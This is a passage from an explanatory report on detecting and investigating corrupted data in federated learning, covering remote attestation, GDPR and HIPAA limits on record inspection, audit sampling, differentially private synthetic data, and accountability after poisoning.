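Secure hardware can provide evidence about how a client produced its update. In remote attestation, a processor computes a digital fingerprint of the program it has loaded and signs that fingerprint with a secret key installed by the manufacturer. The server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved training program. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* uses this technique to defend against malicious clients.

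If the hardware is secure, every update must come from the approved program running on some data, so an attacker can no longer invent an update or multiply it by 100. This would rule out most of the falsified updates that defences try to detect, without the server having to see them.

The attacker can still choose the data. Someone with a genuine phone and keyboard app can type false sentences, and the app will train on them correctly. If sensors signed their readings, an attacker would have to fake what the sensor records instead of the reading itself. A camera could sign each photograph to prove that it took the picture, but it couldn't prove that a stop sign in front of it was real. Diagnoses are even harder to check, because they come from a doctor's judgement, which no device can confirm.

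Attestation also requires trusting the manufacturer and the hardware's resistance to tampering. Clients can use it to check the server too. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest it as one way to reassure clients about the code that handles their first key exchange, when a malicious server could impersonate other clients.

### What privacy law allows an operator to inspect

The most direct way to find wrong labels is to look at the records. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts this but does not ban it. Its principle of data minimisation, in Article 5, requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. If checking 100 records is enough, the operator would find it hard to justify copying 50,000.

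Article 9 of the GDPR gives health data extra protection by prohibiting their processing unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or certain kinds of scientific research with legal safeguards. A hospital that may use its records to treat patients can't assume it may also show them to a company that is training a model.

The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, but this duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. That is normally the hospital. Article 28 gives controllers a right to audit the processors that handle data on their behalf. If the hospitals are the controllers and the federation's operator is their processor, this right lets the hospitals audit the operator but doesn't let the operator check the hospitals' labels. The operator would have to negotiate that right in a contract, and the audit would still need a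 legal basis.

In the United States, the privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) similarly limit many disclosures to the minimum necessary. They also let a hospital hire an outside firm to review records under a written agreement that binds the firm to protect them. Checking the quality of the hospital's own records fits this arrangement fairly well. It is less clear whether a review meant mainly to improve another company's product does.

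Data on phones are harder to check. European rules on electronic communications generally require the user's consent before a company reads information stored on a device, unless reading it is strictly necessary for a service the user requested. Private messages also contain information about the people the user is writing to, who have not given consent.

### Auditing a few hospitals or millions of phones

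A small federation of hospitals could require audits in its membership agreement. An auditor would visit each hospital, draw records at random and have a specialist compare the labels with the scans or test results. The records would stay at the hospital, and the operator would receive only the error rate.

If an auditor checks 100 randomly chosen records and finds no errors, the hospital's true error rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence. Checking ten hospitals this way would require reviewing 1,000 records, which is expensive but possible. The hospital with 20 wrong diagnoses in every 100 cases of disease A would almost certainly fail if the auditor sampled cases of that disease separately. But a random sample of all the hospital's records might include no cases of a rare disease.

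For a phone app, random audits would achieve little even if they were legal and users agreed to them. Suppose an attacker controls 0.01% of a billion phones, the highest share that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic for falsified updates. The operator would have to inspect about 30,000 phones for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the attacker's 100,000.

A hospital could also pass an audit and then train on different records. To prevent this, it could publish a digital fingerprint of its dataset when the auditor visits, and an attested training program could reject any data that don't match it. The auditor would check that the labels are true and the hardware would check that the hospital uses them, so each would cover the other's main gap. But the dataset would change as new patients arrive, so the hospital would need regular audits.

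### Looking for faults through synthetic examples

An operator can also look for faults without seeing any client's real records. The clients jointly train a generator, a model that produces artificial examples similar to their data, and engineers inspect its output. If an app update has turned many users' photographs upside down, many of the artificial photographs should be upside down too.

The generator must not reproduce anyone's actual records, so the clients train it with differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit the influence of each contribution. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues give the standard definition. A procedure $\mathcal M$ is $\epsilon$-differentially private if, for any two databases $x$ and $y$ that differ in one entry and any set of results $S$,

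$$P[\mathcal M(x)\in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\,P[\mathcal M(y)\in S]$$

If one entry means one client's whole dataset, this also limits how well an inspection can detect a single corrupted client. Suppose engineers use a generator with $\epsilon = 1$, and their inspection raises an alarm 5% of the time when no client's data are corrupted. If one client's data are corrupted, the chance of an alarm is at most $e \times 5\%$, or about 14%. This limit rises to about 37% with two corrupted clients and about 95% with three.

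These are upper limits, and a real inspection would probably do worse. Repeating the inspection doesn't avoid the problem, because every release of information adds to the total $\epsilon$ and weakens clients' privacy. Synthetic examples are therefore suited to finding faults that affect many clients, such as a software bug, but they can't reliably show whether one trusted hospital has bad records, because differential privacy is designed to hide what any one client contributed.

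### Finding out what happened afterwards

When checks fail, an operator may still want to know who corrupted the model. *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Mohammed, Alhadidi and Ngom, 2026), a survey that has not yet been peer reviewed, defines accountability as being able to identify those responsible, inspect the evidence and justify corrective action. The evidence must show who acted, what changed and when, and someone independent must be able to verify it.

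A company that trains a model on its own servers can record where its data came from and what happened during training. In federated learning, clients keep their raw data hidden, their behaviour is hard to observe, and secure aggregation keeps their individual updates out of the server's records. The server's logs also aren't sufficient evidence, because the server itself could change clients' weights, send different models to different clients or help a malicious client plant a backdoor.

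Mohammed and colleagues note that tools already exist for verifying aggregation, tracing clients and recording where data came from. But they find that few studies combine these tools with defences against corrupted updates, and no common framework covers privacy, robustness and accountability together.

Some of the cryptography described above could supply the missing evidence. If clients commit to their updates, as in RoFL, an investigator could later ask a suspected client to reveal one, and the commitment would show whether the client had substituted a different one. If the client had also published a fingerprint of its dataset, the investigator could check that the records hadn't changed, then repeat the training to see whether doing so produced the same update. Clients would have to keep old records and the random settings used in training, and revealing an update would reduce their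 privacy.

At the clinic that regularly records one disease as another, such an investigation would find a valid proof, an approved program and an unaltered dataset. A specialist would still have to re-examine the patients' test results to find the mistake. By then the model would have learned the mistake, and the operator might have to restart training from a version saved before the clinic joined.
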